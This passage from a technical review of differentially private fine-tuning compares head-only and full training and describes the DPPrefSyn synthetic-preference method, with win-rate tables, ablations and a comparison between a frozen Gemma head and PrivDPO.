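Every training step on the head uses some of the privacy budget, which leaves less for the rest of the network. In the 2024 theory, full fine-tuning is best when noise is low, head-first training is best at intermediate levels, and training only the head is best when noise is high. The ResNet-50 results follow this order. At σ = 0.3, Ke and colleagues also varied the number of passes spent on the head from zero to ten, and accuracy rose and then fell. Without privacy, every extra pass on the head lowered accuracy. The best share for the head should therefore grow as ε shrinks,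 until the rest of the network gets none. For the other noise levels, they tested only an even split, so the experiments don't show how quickly the best share changes.

Better hyperparameters may prevent much of the distortion. *Why Does Private Fine-Tuning Resist Differential Privacy Noise?* (Zhao et al., 2025) studied image models pretrained on ImageNet and then trained privately on part of CIFAR-10. With poorly chosen hyperparameters, the noise degraded the features considerably, especially under strict privacy. With well-chosen hyperparameters, the noise had little effect on the features, and accuracy stayed high. Some of the 30-point gap between training the head and training the whole ResNet-50 may therefore be due to the hyperparameters and not an unavoidable result of training more weights.

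Results also differ between images and text. *Differentially Private Image Classification from Features* describes earlier findings that private training works best when it changes only the last layer. For language models, *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) found good trade-offs between privacy and performance with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Prefix-tuning, which freezes the model and learns a few vectors that act like extra text before the input, did much worse. Prefix-tuning usually trains very few weights, so the number of trained weights alone doesn't determine how well a method performs under private training.

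### Reducing the number of features

A frozen representation can also have too many features for a small budget. Gao and Yang address this with DPPrefSyn, which learns rewards from private preferences and uses those rewards to build a synthetic dataset.

DPPrefSyn first passes each response, together with its prompt, through a public text-embedding model and subtracts the rejected response's vector from the preferred one's. A private form of principal component analysis (PCA) then reduces each difference from 1,024 numbers to 20 by keeping the directions in which the differences vary most. A private clustering algorithm sorts the reduced differences into five groups, and DP-SGD trains a separate linear reward for each group. For ε from 1 to 8, PCA and clustering each receive an eighth of the budget, and reward training receives the remaining three quarters.

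To create the synthetic data, a public language model writes five responses to each of many public prompts. DPPrefSyn picks one of the five rewards at random, with probability proportional to the size of its group, and pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. It drops pairs with nearly equal scores. A developer can then train any model on the result without using more of the privacy budget.

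The rates from the theory section give a rough idea of how much this helps. Sampling error is proportional to d/n and privacy error to d²/(n²ε²), so going from 1,024 features to 20 divides the first by 51 and the second by about 2,600. Splitting the pairs evenly among five groups and using a quarter of the budget elsewhere makes these reductions smaller, to about 10-fold for sampling error and 60-fold for privacy error.

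PCA may reduce the reward model's capacity, because it chooses directions by how much responses vary along them, not by how well they predict preferences. Suppose responses differ greatly in a direction that annotators don't care about, and only slightly in one that decides every choice. PCA with a single dimension would keep the first, and the reward model would be right 50% of the time at any ε. Training several rewards increases capacity, since they can represent groups of annotators who want different things.

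Gao and Yang tested this last idea with two simulated annotators, one who preferred answers for primary-school pupils and one who preferred answers for PhD students. Without privacy noise, clustering separated them well, with one annotator accounting for 93.1% of the first group and the other for 95.6% of the second. Real annotators probably differ less sharply than these two.

The main experiments trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, on the synthetic pairs. The win rate is how often GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated Pythia's answers above the preferred responses in the test data, and it isn't comparable with preference accuracy. The table also includes results from training directly on the private data with DP-SGD. Each figure is an average over five seeds.

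| Dataset and method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, synthetic | 55.1% | 56.0% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| HH-RLHF, direct | 35.0% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 36.7% | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| OpenAssistant, synthetic | 9.9% | 10.3% | 11.0% | 11.9% | 12.1% | 12.4% |
| OpenAssistant, direct | 5.7% | 6.0% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 8.2% |
| Reddit summaries, synthetic | 67.5% | 68.1% | 68.5% | 68.6% | 71.0% | 72.2% |
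| Reddit summaries, direct | 59.7% | 62.2% | 62.0% | 63.0% | 63.1% | 64.5% |

On HH-RLHF, the synthetic method's win rate rose by only 2.4 points between ε = 0.5 and no privacy. This flat curve is weak evidence about the capacity of a 20-feature reward, because Pythia was mainly learning to imitate a stronger model's answers. At ε = 0.5, ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred synthetic responses gave a 54.9% win rate, and the DPO stage that followed added just 0.2 points.

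Changing the model that writes the synthetic responses had a much larger effect than changing ε when Gao and Yang trained Qwen-3-4B on OpenAssistant. At ε = 4, Qwen-3-4B's win rate was 51.7% with responses from Llama-3-8B and 86.5% with responses from another Qwen model, with the same reward model features, private data and budget. Removing privacy added only about half a point in either case, so changing the generator raised the plateau by about 35 points. But for Gemma-2-2B, the choice of generator made almost no difference.

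Direct training on OpenAssistant plateaued for a different reason. Its win rate stayed between 6.0% and 6.3% from ε = 1 to ε = 8, but reached 8.2% without privacy. Since the same model can do better on the same data, the difference must come from noise, clipping or training settings.

### Tests of dimension, clusters and features

Gao and Yang also varied individual parts of DPPrefSyn on OpenAssistant at ε = 4. Win rates were 11.0% with 10 PCA dimensions, 11.9% with 20 and 11.5% with 30. This would be expected if 10 dimensions lose useful signal and 30 let in more noise, but the gaps are about as large as the standard deviations between seeds, which range from 0.5 to 1.0 points. Before the DPO stage, 10 dimensions did best. Removing PCA made the results worse. Results improved when the number of groups went from one to three, and changed little with five or eight.

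These tests cover only one budget. If the theory is right about the trade-off, the best number of dimensions should grow with ε, and reducing the dimensions should matter much less without privacy. Repeating the tests at ε = 0.5 and without privacy would show how much preference signal PCA discards.

Changing the embedding model tests the frozen features more directly. At ε = 4, switching to a different public embedding model raised the win rate from 11.9% to 13.0%, above the 12.4% that the original features reached without privacy. A third embedding model gave 12.2%. Better features may therefore raise the win rate more than removing the privacy constraint does with the original features, as expected if the features' capacity is the limit. However, the 1.2-point gain is only about twice its standard error, and it is the larger of the gains from two alternative models. A non-private run with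 the better features would show whether their plateau is also higher.

*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to reduce dimensions without freezing the features. The method finds the main directions of the gradients during training, projects each gradient onto them, adds noise only there, and maps the result back to the full set of weights. It improved accuracy under strict privacy. Limiting updates to a small set of directions could create its own capacity limit if some preferences require changes in other directions.

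### The Gemma head and PrivDPO at the same ε

Cho and Sun's frozen Gemma head and PrivDPO both have results on HH-RLHF at privacy budgets of 0.5 and 1.

| | Gemma head | PrivDPO with Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at ε = 0.5 | 58.9% | 59.4% |
| Accuracy at ε = 1 | 59.4% | 63.6% |
| What privacy protects | Prompt, responses and choice | Choice only |
| Training pairs | 32,000 | About 161,000 |
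| Trained part | Linear head | All weights |
| Test pairs | 8,000 from the training file | Standard test set |

At ε = 1, PrivDPO is ahead by 4.2 points. This comparison can't show whether training all the weights raises accuracy above the ceiling of a frozen model, because the two experiments differ in other ways. Cho and Sun's guarantee is much stricter at the same ε. PrivDPO also had five times as many pairs. Even with their choices randomised at ε = 1, those pairs are equivalent to about 34,000 with true labels, and their gradients carry no further privacy noise. The test pairs also differ.

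The choice of pretrained model could account for the whole gap. At ε = 1, the three models of about this size that Jiang and colleagues trained with PrivDPO differed by five points. The lowest score, 59.8% for Pythia-2.8B, is almost the same as the Gemma head's, even though PrivDPO trained every weight in Pythia. A fair comparison would start from the same pretrained model and train only a head in one run and every weight in another, with the same pairs and the same definition of privacy. It would also repeat both runs without privacy.
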